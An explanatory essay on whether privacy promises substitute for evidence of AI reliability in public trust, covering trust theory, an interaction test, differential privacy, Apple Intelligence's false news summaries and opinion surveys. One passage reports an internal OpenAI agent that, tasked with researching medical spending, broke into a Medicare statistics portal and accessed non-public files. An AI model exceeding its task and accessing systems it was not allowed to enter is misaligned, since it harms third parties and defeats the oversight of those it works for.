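# Does privacy assurance substitute for behavioural reliability in public trust of AI?

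## What would it mean for privacy assurance to substitute for reliability?

Privacy assurance is any promise, label, certificate or technical guarantee about how a company collects, stores, uses or shares personal data. Behavioural reliability is how consistently an AI system gives correct outputs and acts as its users and developers intend. People who use AI products often hear that their data is safe but seldom learn how often the product is right. They may therefore base their trust on a promise about data instead of evidence about performance. Researchers have mostly studied privacy and trust separately. *Evaluating privacy, security, and trust perceptions in conversational AI* (Leschanowsky, Rech and colleagues, 2024) reviews user studies of voice assistants and chatbots, including 100 papers on privacy and security and 58 on trust. Only three papers appeared in both searches.

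The maker of an assistant that answers household tax questions could state that the company deletes conversations after thirty days, never trains on them and passes nothing to advertisers. A user who believes this has a reason to type in her salary, but no reason yet to copy the assistant's answer onto her tax return. The maker could also report that the assistant gave 40 wrong answers on 1,000 test questions. If she believes that, she has a reason to act on most answers, at least to questions like those in the test, but the error rate gives her no reason to think that her salary stays private.

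Even a known error rate justifies less trust than it seems to. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trusting a model to be correct requires some understanding of the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A user who knows that a model is wrong 4 percent of the time still doesn't know whether the mistakes fall on rare questions or on the kind she asks.

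### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust here means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system or company, based on what they expect it to do. This definition adapts one from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which was about employees and managers. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but they don't trust him with bad news.

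Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system or company that would justify trust, whether or not people perceive them. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machines, defines overtrust as trust that exceeds what the machine can do. One of its examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The review also describes the functional specificity of trust, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between parts of a system. Someone whose trust is highly specific can trust an assistant's data storage while doubting its arithmetic. If specificity is low, the person has one attitude to the whole product, and good news about any part can improve it.

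A person can also have the right level of trust by luck. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) calls trust "warranted" only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Suppose the tax assistant is very accurate, and a user trusts its answers because she has seen a privacy certificate. Her level of trust is appropriate, but it would stay the same if the next version gave twice as many wrong answers and kept the certificate.

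Reliance means acting on a system's output, and it can differ from the trust that people report. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that objectively measured whether people accepted correct AI advice and rejected incorrect advice. They conclude that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A user may get good results by following every suggestion from a highly accurate system without being able to tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

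People can also use AI heavily while trusting it little. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science about explanations of electrical circuits written by humans and by AI. The students doubted the AI's accuracy but used it heavily. One knew that it made mistakes but added, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me." Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, and this student cared about privacy from teachers and classmates, which a company's data policy does not affect. Still, the case shows why evidence that a privacy promise increases use does not establish that it increases trust.

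### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman argue that one person's trust in another depends on the truster's general readiness to trust and on the trusted party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. In Mayer and colleagues' example, a would-be mentor may be thoroughly honest and still know too little about the profession to help.

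Privacy assurance mainly concerns integrity, while evidence of reliability mainly concerns ability. When Mayer and colleagues compared their scheme with a longer, earlier list of conditions for trust, they placed discreetness and promise fulfilment under integrity, and a company that promises not to pass on conversations is promising to be discreet. Lee and See use nearly the same scheme for machines. They divide the grounds of trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it), and match these to ability, integrity and benevolence. Confidentiality belongs under process, and reliability under performance.

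Both claims need the word "mainly". Keeping data safe takes skill as well as honesty, since a company can sincerely mean to follow its privacy policy and still lose the data to an intruder. Behavioural reliability includes staying within what users intend. If an assistant files a tax form when the user asked only for a draft, the fault looks more like a breach of faith than a lack of competence. Earlier researchers also disagree about how to classify reliability, one of a set of trust factors from the management scholar Mishra. Mayer and colleagues count it towards integrity, because an unreliable colleague is someone who does not do what he said he would, while Lee and See count it as performance.

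A company makes the privacy promise, while the error rate describes a piece of software, so people may be judging different things when they respond to each. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties that the truster sees as acting with volition, which suits a company better than a chatbot. When a survey includes the question "How much do you trust this assistant?", each respondent has to decide whether it refers to the company or the software.

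In their 1995 model, Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most to trust early in a relationship, when the truster can learn about it from third parties but has little experience of the other side's goodwill. A certification label, which shows that a product was assessed against stated criteria, is third-party information of this kind. Privacy assurance might therefore matter most to people who have never used the product. But this extends a proposition about colleagues to software, and only data on new and experienced users could support it.

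### Four hypotheses

Suppose that people who see a privacy promise report more trust. At least four different things could be going on.

People may care about privacy and errors separately. A privacy promise would then add the same amount to trust whatever people know about the error rate.

Privacy may instead be a minimum condition for use. If someone thinks an assistant will leak her salary, evidence that it does taxes accurately will sway her only after that worry is resolved. On this hypothesis, privacy and reliability are complements, so each is more valuable when the other is present.

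Spillover occurs when information about one property changes beliefs about another. For example, a user reads that the company encrypts her conversations and concludes that the assistant probably makes fewer mistakes. The privacy information first changes her belief about the assistant's accuracy.

Substitution means that privacy assurance adds more to trust when evidence of reliability is missing than when it is present.

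Spillover and substitution can each occur without the other. A user might raise her estimate of the assistant's accuracy after reading the privacy policy, and still rate it higher because of the policy after seeing the test results, which is spillover without substitution. Another user might want only some sign that the company is serious, so a second sign adds little to her trust. If she never changes her estimate of the error rate, this is substitution without spillover. The troubling case is the combination, in which a privacy promise raises users' estimates of accuracy because nobody has given them better evidence.

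### The interaction test

An experiment can separate most of these hypotheses by assigning people at random to four groups. One group sees neither kind of information, one sees the privacy assurance alone, one sees favourable evidence of reliability alone, and one sees both. Write T for average trust, and let P and R equal 1 if the group sees privacy assurance and reliability evidence respectively, and 0 if it does not. Then

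T = a + bP + cR + dPR

Here a is trust with no information, b is what privacy assurance adds on its own, and c is what reliability evidence adds on its own. The interaction coefficient, d, is the effect of both together minus the sum of their separate effects.

Suppose trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 40 with neither kind of information, 55 with privacy assurance alone and 60 with reliability evidence alone. Then a = 40, b = 15 and c = 20. If the effects add up, trust with both is 40 + 15 + 20 = 75, and d = 0. If trust with both is only 62, then d = 62 − 75 = −13. In that case privacy assurance partly substitutes for reliability evidence, because it adds 15 points among people without that evidence but only b + d = 2 points among people who have it. The table compares these invented figures with another invented set for the minimum condition.

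| Hypothesis | Neither | Privacy alone | Reliability alone | Both | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct concern | 40 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 0 |
| Minimum condition | 40 | 45 | 45 | 75 | +25 |
| Substitution | 40 | 55 | 60 | 62 | −13 |

Spillover has no row because trust scores cannot reveal it.

The test is symmetrical. With d = −13, reliability evidence adds 20 points without the privacy promise and 7 with it, so the same number also supports the claim that reliability substitutes for privacy. The test also needs all four groups, because an experimenter who shows a privacy label to half the participants and tells nobody anything about performance can estimate b but not d.

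A negative d still does not prove substitution, because a ceiling on the scale can also produce one. For example, half the participants might start at 24 and ignore everything they see. The other half might start at 56 and respond strongly, with the privacy promise adding 30 points to their trust, the reliability evidence adding 40, and both together adding 70, so that neither substitutes for the other. The group averages are 40 with neither, 55 with privacy alone and 60 with reliability alone, as before. With both, the responsive half would reach 126, but the scale stops at 100, so the average is (100 + 24) / 2 = 62. These averages match the substitution row of the table. Half the participants are at the top of the scale, even though the average of 62 is well below it.

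Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, demonstrate the same problem with simulated data and show that it disappears when the statistical model treats a top score as "this much or more". Models built for ordered answer categories also help. Ceilings are not the only cause, however. In another of their simulations, a mentoring programme cuts the share of staff who quit from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote workers and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among on-site workers. The drop is larger for on-site workers in percentage points but larger for remote workers as a proportion. Replacing trust ratings with a percentage, such as the share of people who accept the assistant's advice, therefore does not remove the problem. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, also link false discoveries of interactions to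 the properties of the outcome measure.

*Buy three but get only two* argues that the smallest effect in a two-by-two design is always ambiguous, since two additive effects and an unevenly spaced scale could have produced it. In the worked example, privacy adds 8.5 points on average across the two reliability conditions, and reliability evidence adds 13.5. The interaction, halved for comparison, is the smallest of the three at 6.5. If one point near the top of the scale stands for more trust than one point near the middle, a true 75 could easily appear as 62. Uneven spacing could not explain a score below 60 for both together, because then the privacy promise would have lowered trust among people who had seen the reliability evidence. But substitution does not require the promise to lower trust, so a study could miss it or mistake it for a quirk of the scale. Rohrer and Arslan note that detecting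 this kind of interaction, where an effect shrinks in one group without reversing, takes surprisingly large samples.

### What a rise in trust leaves open

Testing for spillover requires a separate question about accuracy, such as "Out of 100 tax questions, how many would this assistant answer correctly?" If people who see only the privacy promise give a higher number than people who see nothing, the promise has spilled over into beliefs about accuracy. A 15-point rise in trust cannot show this, because all 15 points might come from people feeling safer about their data.

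People's perception of a system's accuracy can change when its actual accuracy does not. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants reviewed the output of a simulated system that detected objects in images. Those who corrected the system's bounding boxes judged it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong, and participants in every condition thought it got worse over time, although its accuracy never changed. When the task was classifying texts instead, participants thought the system was improving, although it was not. The study did not involve privacy. The researchers could detect these changes in perception only because they asked participants directly about accuracy.

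The trust questionnaire may also partly measure privacy. Leschanowsky and colleagues found studies that define trust partly by how little a service harms privacy. On such a measure, a privacy promise raises "trust" almost by definition. They also checked whether researchers had tested that their questionnaires measured the intended concept and not a related one. The privacy and security papers did this 63 percent of the time, and the trust papers 27 percent.

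If all of this is in order and a privacy promise does raise trust from 40 to 55, people have not necessarily made a mistake. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep to a particular "contract", meaning a specific thing people expect of it, and that broad trust is built out of many such contracts. Their examples come from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which list accuracy and reliability under technical robustness and put privacy under a separate heading. A person who uses the tax assistant risks both a leak and a wrong answer. A credible privacy promise reduces the risk of a leak, so it is sensible for her to be more willing to use the product. She might even be justified in inferring some care in engineering from careful data handling, if the same companies tend to be good at both.

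People make a mistake if they treat a privacy promise as a reason to trust the assistant's answers. Detecting that mistake requires the assistant's actual error rate and a record of what people do with its wrong answers. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) similarly ties appropriate reliance to whether trust changes with evidence about performance and whether the user's actions match the risk of the task. It is reasonable for a user to enter her salary because she believes the data policy, but not to skip checking the assistant's figure for her tax return for the same reason.

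## What does a privacy guarantee tell you about how an AI system behaves?

The maker of the tax assistant can assure a user in several ways that her salary data is safe. These assurances establish different things about her data, but none of them shows that the assistant gets her tax right.

### The main forms of privacy assurance

The simplest privacy assurance is a promise not to train on user data. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using a large collection of examples, and models sometimes repeat passages from those examples. If a company keeps its promise, a user's salary can't reach a stranger in this way, but the company may still store her conversations or let staff read them.

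A retention limit governs how long a company stores data. If the company deletes every conversation after thirty days, an intruder who breaks in today finds the past thirty days of conversations but nothing older.

Users have to take promises about both privacy and behaviour largely on faith. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, researchers generally cannot verify a cloud service's claim that it does not log certain data, and a new version of the service could accidentally start logging it.

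On-device processing avoids that problem because the model runs on the user's phone or laptop. Attackers then have no central store of data to target, and researchers can inspect the hardware and the software. But the developer has to use a model that fits on the device, and an assistant that runs entirely on a phone can still send the wrong email.

Confidential computing gives a remote server some of the same advantages. The processor isolates the data from whoever operates the machine and produces an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software is running. The user's device checks the attestation before it sends anything. This is much stronger than a written policy, but it doesn't show how well the software works. A server can produce a valid attestation while running a model that gets one tax question in three wrong. Attestation could support a claim about reliability if it covered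 the model's weights and someone had already measured that model's error rate, because the user would then know she was using the tested version.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 27701 is its counterpart for privacy. Both require a company to identify its risks, put controls in place and review them. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it does this within a stated scope, which may be a single product or department. The auditor does not test an AI tax assistant's answers to tax questions. A few labels have broader criteria, such as the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which covers reliability as well as data protection.

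### Evidence about behaviour

The user needs other evidence to judge the assistant's answers. The developer can report an error rate and the results of an instruction-following test, which shows whether the assistant did what the prompt asked. One such test, IFEval, uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, so a model can score well and still get its facts wrong. A system card is a developer's report on a model and usually includes results from tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Incident records list problems that somebody noticed and reported when the system was in use.

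Privacy assurances are often rules without exceptions, while evidence about an AI system's behaviour nearly always describes how often it does something. An engineer can build a server that cannot keep conversations, but nobody knows how to build a language model that cannot make things up. In the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, from January 2025, Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute says that without human oversight, firms cannot systematically guarantee that their models won't make things up. A company can therefore truthfully write "we never keep your data" but not "we are never wrong". This may make privacy easier to advertise, although that is a conjecture.

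### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the most exact of the assurances, because it has a mathematical definition. It applies to an algorithm M that takes in a database and produces an output with some randomness in it. The output might be a statistic, a table or a trained model. M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every two databases x and y that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

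Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so someone who sees the output learns very little about whether that person was in the database. If ε is 0, the output does not depend on the data at all.

The inequality does not depend on whether the system's answers are correct. A tax assistant that replies "You owe £3,000" to everybody, whatever they type, satisfies it with ε = 0. For any set S of possible replies, both probabilities are 1 if S contains "You owe £3,000" and 0 if it does not. This assistant has perfect privacy, but it is useless to anyone who does not owe £3,000. Another assistant might calculate every tax bill correctly and still provide no privacy, because it publishes each user's salary on a website.

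So neither property implies the other, although the same companies may tend to be good at both.

Even as a promise about privacy, differential privacy is narrower than it sounds. Suppose a health survey shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premium of a man it knows to be a smoker. The survey has harmed him, but it would have done so even if he had never taken part, so differential privacy has not failed. The guarantee also covers only the output, and does not protect the database if someone breaks into the server.

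The value of ε means little until the company states what counts as one record. If it counts each message as a record and sets ε at 0.1, then ε for all the messages of a user who wrote 500 is 500 × 0.1 = 50. The number e^50 is so large that the inequality rules out practically nothing. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is official guidance written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help organisations judge such claims.

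### When protecting data costs accuracy

Deleting a conversation does not make the answer already given any worse, but differential privacy reduces accuracy because it adds randomness.

Social scientists developed an early version of the idea, randomised response, for asking embarrassing questions. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever hidden income from the tax office. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is. A yes therefore doesn't prove that someone has hidden income, since the coin may have produced it. Someone who has hidden income says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the ratio for the answer no is also 3, so the procedure satisfies the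 definition with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The researcher can still estimate the true share of people who have hidden income. If that share is p, she should expect yes answers from a share of

(3/4) × p + (1/4) × (1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

so she doubles the share she observes and subtracts 1/2. But doubling the observed share also doubles its error. If everyone simply told the truth and the true share were one half, the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. With the coins it is about 3.2 points, and the researcher would need 4,000 people to bring it back to 1.6.

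More generally, suppose the recorded answer is true with probability t, where t is at least one half. Then ε = ln(t / (1 − t)), and when the true share is one half, the standard error is 1.6 points divided by (2t − 1).

| Chance that a recorded answer is true | ε | Standard error with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 1.6 points |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.0 points |
| 75% | 1.1 | 3.2 points |
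| 60% | 0.4 | 7.9 points |
| 50% | 0 | no estimate possible |

In the last row, every answer is a coin toss, so privacy is perfect but the survey is worthless, like the assistant that tells everyone they owe £3,000.

On a large database, the loss of accuracy can be tiny. Suppose that statisticians count how many of the more than 300 million people in the 2010 US census had each of 10,000 first names, and add enough noise to satisfy the definition with ε = 1. With 95 percent probability, no count will be wrong by more than about 12 people. The same kind of noise distorts counts of small groups far more in proportion to their size. At ε = 0.1, the standard method shifts a count by ten people on average, which hardly matters for a town of 10,000 but makes a count of 20 patients with a rare disease almost meaningless. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidance, told NIST that small groups may even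 need extra noise because they stand out more, and that no simple rule exists for balancing privacy against usefulness.

Training a model with differential privacy involves the same trade-off. The model can still learn patterns that many records share, but it is likely to miss those that appear in only a few. The tax assistant might then do worst for people with unusual tax affairs, who probably need it most.

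### Failures of privacy and behaviour together

Privacy and behavioural reliability are separate properties, but one incident can be a failure of both. If a chatbot recites a stranger's phone number from its training data, it leaks personal data and also does something its developer did not intend. Privacy measures that reduce such leaks therefore improve behaviour too. Apple (2024) reports that it filters social security and credit card numbers out of the public web text on which it trains its models, which makes the models less likely to produce them. Training with differential privacy has a similar effect because it limits how much any one record can influence the output.

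A false statement about a real person is both an error and a misuse of personal data, and some data protection laws require personal data to be accurate. The usual privacy promises do not prevent such statements. They protect a product's users, but the person the statement is about may never have used the product.

The same gap appears when AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, get into other people's systems. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and that it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. The Australian government revealed the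 breach in September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information.

The harm to privacy therefore seems to have been small, but the case shows the limits of privacy assurance. OpenAI could have kept every promise to its customers about training and retention without protecting Australian patients, many of whom have presumably never used its products. Their privacy depended on whether the agent stayed within its task, which is a matter of behavioural reliability.

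The case also shows the value of keeping records. OpenAI documented the breach almost two months after it happened, after reviewing what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That review would have been impossible if the company had deleted each run as soon as it ended. Those runs were internal, so keeping them probably put little customer data at risk. Conversations with the public are harder to handle, because the record that would help someone investigate a bad answer is the one the user wants deleted.

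A company can reduce this conflict by collecting statistics rather than conversations, and by letting users choose to send in bad answers. But people report only the errors they notice, so a user who unknowingly copies a plausible but wrong figure onto her tax return won't report it.

### Apple Intelligence

Apple offered unusually strong privacy assurance for its AI features, but one of them then failed publicly on accuracy. In 2024 the company introduced Apple Intelligence, which writes and summarises text on iPhones, iPads and Macs. At launch it used a model with about 3 billion weights on the device and a larger one on Apple's servers, under a system called Private Cloud Compute.

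Apple set five requirements for that system. The servers must use personal data only to fulfil the user's request, and keep none of it after sending the response. Technology, not just policy, must enforce the guarantees. Apple's staff must have no way to bypass them, even in an emergency. An attacker must not be able to single out one user's data without attempting to compromise the whole system. Outside researchers must be able to verify all this.

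To meet these requirements, the user's device accepts only servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software, and it encrypts each request so that only those servers can read it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in to a distant machine. Apple can still collect a small set of audited measurements, but cannot look up what a user asked or what the model replied. All five requirements concern data, so a server could meet them all while running a model that summarises badly.

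Apple tested its summaries by having people grade 750 responses for each type of summary on five dimensions. It classed a summary as poor if it did badly on any one of them. Apple charted the shares of good and poor summaries and reported that its models generally did better than a comparable model. It also acknowledged that summaries sometimes lost important nuance.

In December 2024 the feature turned a BBC headline into a false notification that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists other false alerts that carried the BBC's logo, including one that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, sent before he had played it, and another that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. A *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for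 Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested".

The BBC complained in December. In January, the BBC reports, Apple promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps after further criticism.

Apple had broken no privacy promise. Willison's (2024) understanding was that the small on-device model wrote the summaries. If so, the phone did not have to send the headlines anywhere to summarise them. An iPhone owner who believed the alert because Apple protects her data would have been misled about Mangione, even though she was right about the data.

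The privacy design may have contributed to the errors, since a model must be small to fit on a phone, and larger models usually summarise better. But size is probably not the whole explanation, because a smaller model can invent less. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) describes a test in which Apple's on-device model summarised 900 ambiguous social scenarios. In 15 percent of them, it added an association that was not in the text, and 72 percent of those additions followed a stereotype. A Google model one third of the size added associations in only 6 percent of the scenarios. The ambiguity was deliberate, so 15 percent is not an error rate for ordinary notifications, and the test did not involve the false headlines.

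Outsiders can measure an AI system's behaviour without seeing anyone's private messages. AI Forensics wrote its own test cases and, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, ran them through the interface Apple offers to app developers. Strict privacy makes it harder to investigate a particular failure afterwards, but it is no obstacle to publishing an error rate.

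Apple restored news summaries in July 2025, in a test version of its phone software, iOS 26. Users could choose which categories of app to summarise. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) notes that news summaries appeared in italics, labelled as the work of Apple Intelligence. Only the news category carried a warning in red, which AppleInsider quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Apple was therefore telling users that summaries could be unreliable as they chose whether to turn them on, but not how often summaries were wrong.

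In 2026 Apple replaced the models with a new generation built with Google, and in September it released iOS 27 with a major overhaul of Apple Intelligence (Christoffel, *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*, 2026). The most demanding requests now go to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same five requirements apply there, although the company planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

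Apple reports that graders preferred the new on-device model's text on 45.6 percent of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3 percent. It also reports that overall satisfaction with the main server model's responses rose by roughly 36 percent relative to the 2025 version. Apple doesn't give the starting figure, so that could mean a rise from 50 to 68 percent or from 25 to 34. The graders also assessed truthfulness, but Apple's announcement includes no separate figure for it and no error rate for notification summaries. In the same announcement, Apple promises without qualification that Private Cloud Compute never stores user data or shares it with anyone, "including Apple".

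## Do people worry more about their data or about AI making mistakes?

In surveys that cover both, more people usually worry about AI making mistakes than about their data. But several of the largest surveys cover data and leave out wrong answers, so they can't settle the question. The answer matters for substitution because a privacy promise could win the trust of people who care little about errors simply by addressing what they do care about. If people care a good deal about errors, their trust in a product with no published error rate needs another explanation.

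### Surveys that ask about both

YouGov's *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms* covers people who use generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Their most common concern was accuracy (57 percent), followed by privacy and data security (45 percent).

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that the most common barrier to using AI was a lack of trust in AI content, cited by 38 percent. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that 32 percent in the same survey cited privacy and data security. The six-point gap is small, and "lack of trust in AI content" is ambiguous. It fits someone who doubts a chatbot's answers, but perhaps also someone who is tired of fake pictures in her news feed.

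King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, by contrast, suggests that people worry more about their data. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for it in June 2026 and found that 42 percent deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of privacy and security concerns. Both results could be right, because people who doubt AI's answers may never start using it, while those who find the answers useful may still avoid sharing private details such as their salary.

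Both worries also rank near the top in a survey of more than 5,000 AI users by the market research firm Kantar for the cryptocurrency company Tether. Nearly half of these users did not trust current AI companies. According to CIO Dive, their main concerns were data privacy and collection, accuracy and reliability, and dependence on an internet connection. It is unusual for dependence on a connection to rank so high. Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, sees the results as a clear opportunity for AI that runs on the user's own device, which would help with the worries about data and connections but not by itself with accuracy. Tether's interest does not make Kantar's figures wrong, but sponsors usually have a say in what a survey asks, and users are unlikely to rank a worry first if the survey doesn't ask about it.

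### What people say in their own words

When people who already use AI are asked about their worries without a list of options, they mention errors about twice as often as surveillance. *What worries people about AI*, an infographic by Wanyoike (2026) in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, lists unreliability first, at 26.7 percent. Jobs and the economy follow at 22.3 percent and autonomy at 21.9 percent, with misinformation at 13.6 percent and surveillance at 13.1 percent.

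The infographic credits a "Digital 2026 Mid-Year Global Update Report", but its figures appear to come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. EMSNow's *What Do 81,000 AI Users Actually Worry About?* reports the same top three worries, with figures that match to the decimal, from 80,508 interviews that Anthropic held with Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. The "people" in The Star's headline therefore appear to be customers of one AI company.

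In the original study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, an AI interviewer talked to users in their own languages, and Claude helped to analyse their answers. Anthropic says its interview tool looks for themes in the answers and researchers help to validate and interpret the findings. One person's answer could count under several headings, and AI Native Landscape's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* gives an average of 2.3 worries per person. Some people may therefore have mentioned both errors and surveillance.

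Some answers must have been hard to sort. "It makes things up and people believe it", for example, could count as unreliability, misinformation or both. But about 21,500 people (26.7 percent of the interviews) raised errors and about 10,500 (13.1 percent) raised surveillance, so ordinary sorting mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap.

The sample is a bigger problem, because it leaves out anyone who avoids Claude for fear of what happens to their data. Anthropic also told users beforehand that it might publish their answers with identifying details removed, which may have put off those who worry most about privacy. The newsletter SavvyMonk adds that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, which may have influenced the answers.

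People seem more likely to report worry about data when a survey gives them a list of answers. Among the Claude users, 13.1 percent brought up surveillance, while 45 percent of YouGov's British users named privacy and data security, 3.4 times the share. For errors, the shares were 26.7 and 57 percent, a difference of 2.1 times. A list may remind people of worries they would not have raised themselves, and this might matter more for data because users run into mistakes directly, whereas a leak usually happens out of sight. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the two groups differ in many ways and "surveillance" is narrower than "privacy and data security".

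Open questions can also steer people's answers. YouGov used its own AI interviewer to ask more than 1,200 UK adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Worries about trust, control and misuse were prominent in the answers. But a question about what to say to a company's leader may lead people to think more about the leader's conduct than about its chatbot's mistakes. The respondents had also volunteered to talk to an AI, so they are not representative of the country.

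A general worry about AI can also be partly a worry about errors. In *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, 69 percent of respondents were worried about how businesses use AI in ways that affect them. When Which? asked why, some expressed a general distrust of AI, some said it makes mistakes, and others blamed bad companies or criminals who misuse it.

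### Surveys that leave one side out

For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the American research organisation NORC asked people whether they trust what AI tells them, but not about their data. Other surveys covered data but not trust in what AI says. They include surveys by two polling companies, Morning Consult, in Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), and Ipsos, reprinted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) uses a survey of the organisation's member countries, most of them rich. The campaign group People vs Big Tech commissioned a YouGov poll, which Euronews reported on 2 December 2026 in *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026). The group's own account is Palstra's *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech* (2026).

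| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | 1,090 US adults, November 2025 | "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" | 5% a lot, 45% some, 31% not much, 19% not at all |
| Laughlin | 1,048 US adults, May 2026 | Which of 16 negative statements about US AI companies do you agree with? (paraphrased) | 39% spread of misinformation, 33% misuse of personal data |
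| OECD | Adults in OECD countries, 2025 | How confident are you, from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI will achieve each of six outcomes? (paraphrased) | 43% confident of better-tailored services, 32% of data protection |
| Stanford HAI | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, March to April 2025 | "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data" | 48% agree |
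| Palstra | 1,002 to 1,123 adults in each of six EU countries, November 2026 | Do you trust technology companies to protect your data when they develop AI? (paraphrased) | 52% to 72% do not, depending on the country |

None of the 16 statements in Laughlin's list is that AI products get things wrong, so someone who paid a tax penalty because of a chatbot's mistake would have no suitable statement to choose. The closest is the most popular one, that the products "have been used to spread misinformation or fake content". But that statement is about people misusing the products, which can happen even when a product works reliably, as when it makes the fake video a fraudster asked for.

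Three of the statements concern data. Thirty-three percent agreed that AI companies collect and misuse it, 32 percent that the companies train AI on it without clear consent, and 30 percent that the companies' products have been or will be used for mass surveillance. Splitting a subject into several statements can lower its rank. The share who agreed with at least one of the three could be as low as 33 percent, if everyone who agreed with the second or third also agreed with the first, or as high as 95 percent, if nobody agreed with more than one. It would exceed the 39 percent for misinformation if just over 6 percent of adults agreed with the second or third statement but not the first, which seems quite likely.

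The same survey asked what effect AI would have on 11 areas of life over the next five years, and people were most pessimistic about privacy. The share who expected a good effect on it was 24 percentage points lower than the share who expected a bad one. None of the 11 areas was about whether AI gives correct answers. The closest was news and information, where the gap was 10 points in the same direction.

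In the OECD survey, "confident" means an answer of 6 or more. The 11-point gap between tailored services and data protection doesn't necessarily mean that people trust AI's competence more than its handling of data, because a tailored service can still be wrong. For example, a tax office could use AI to write each taxpayer a personal letter with the wrong amount in it. The outcome most relevant to catching errors is human oversight of critical decisions, and 37 percent were confident of it. People who weren't confident weren't all worried, since for each outcome up to a quarter of people gave the middle answer or said they didn't know.

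The Ipsos survey in Stanford HAI's report includes one statement about how AI behaves. Fifty-five percent of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, seven points more than the share who trusted companies with their data. But bias is only one kind of unreliability, and people may judge a technology less harshly than they judge the companies that sell it.

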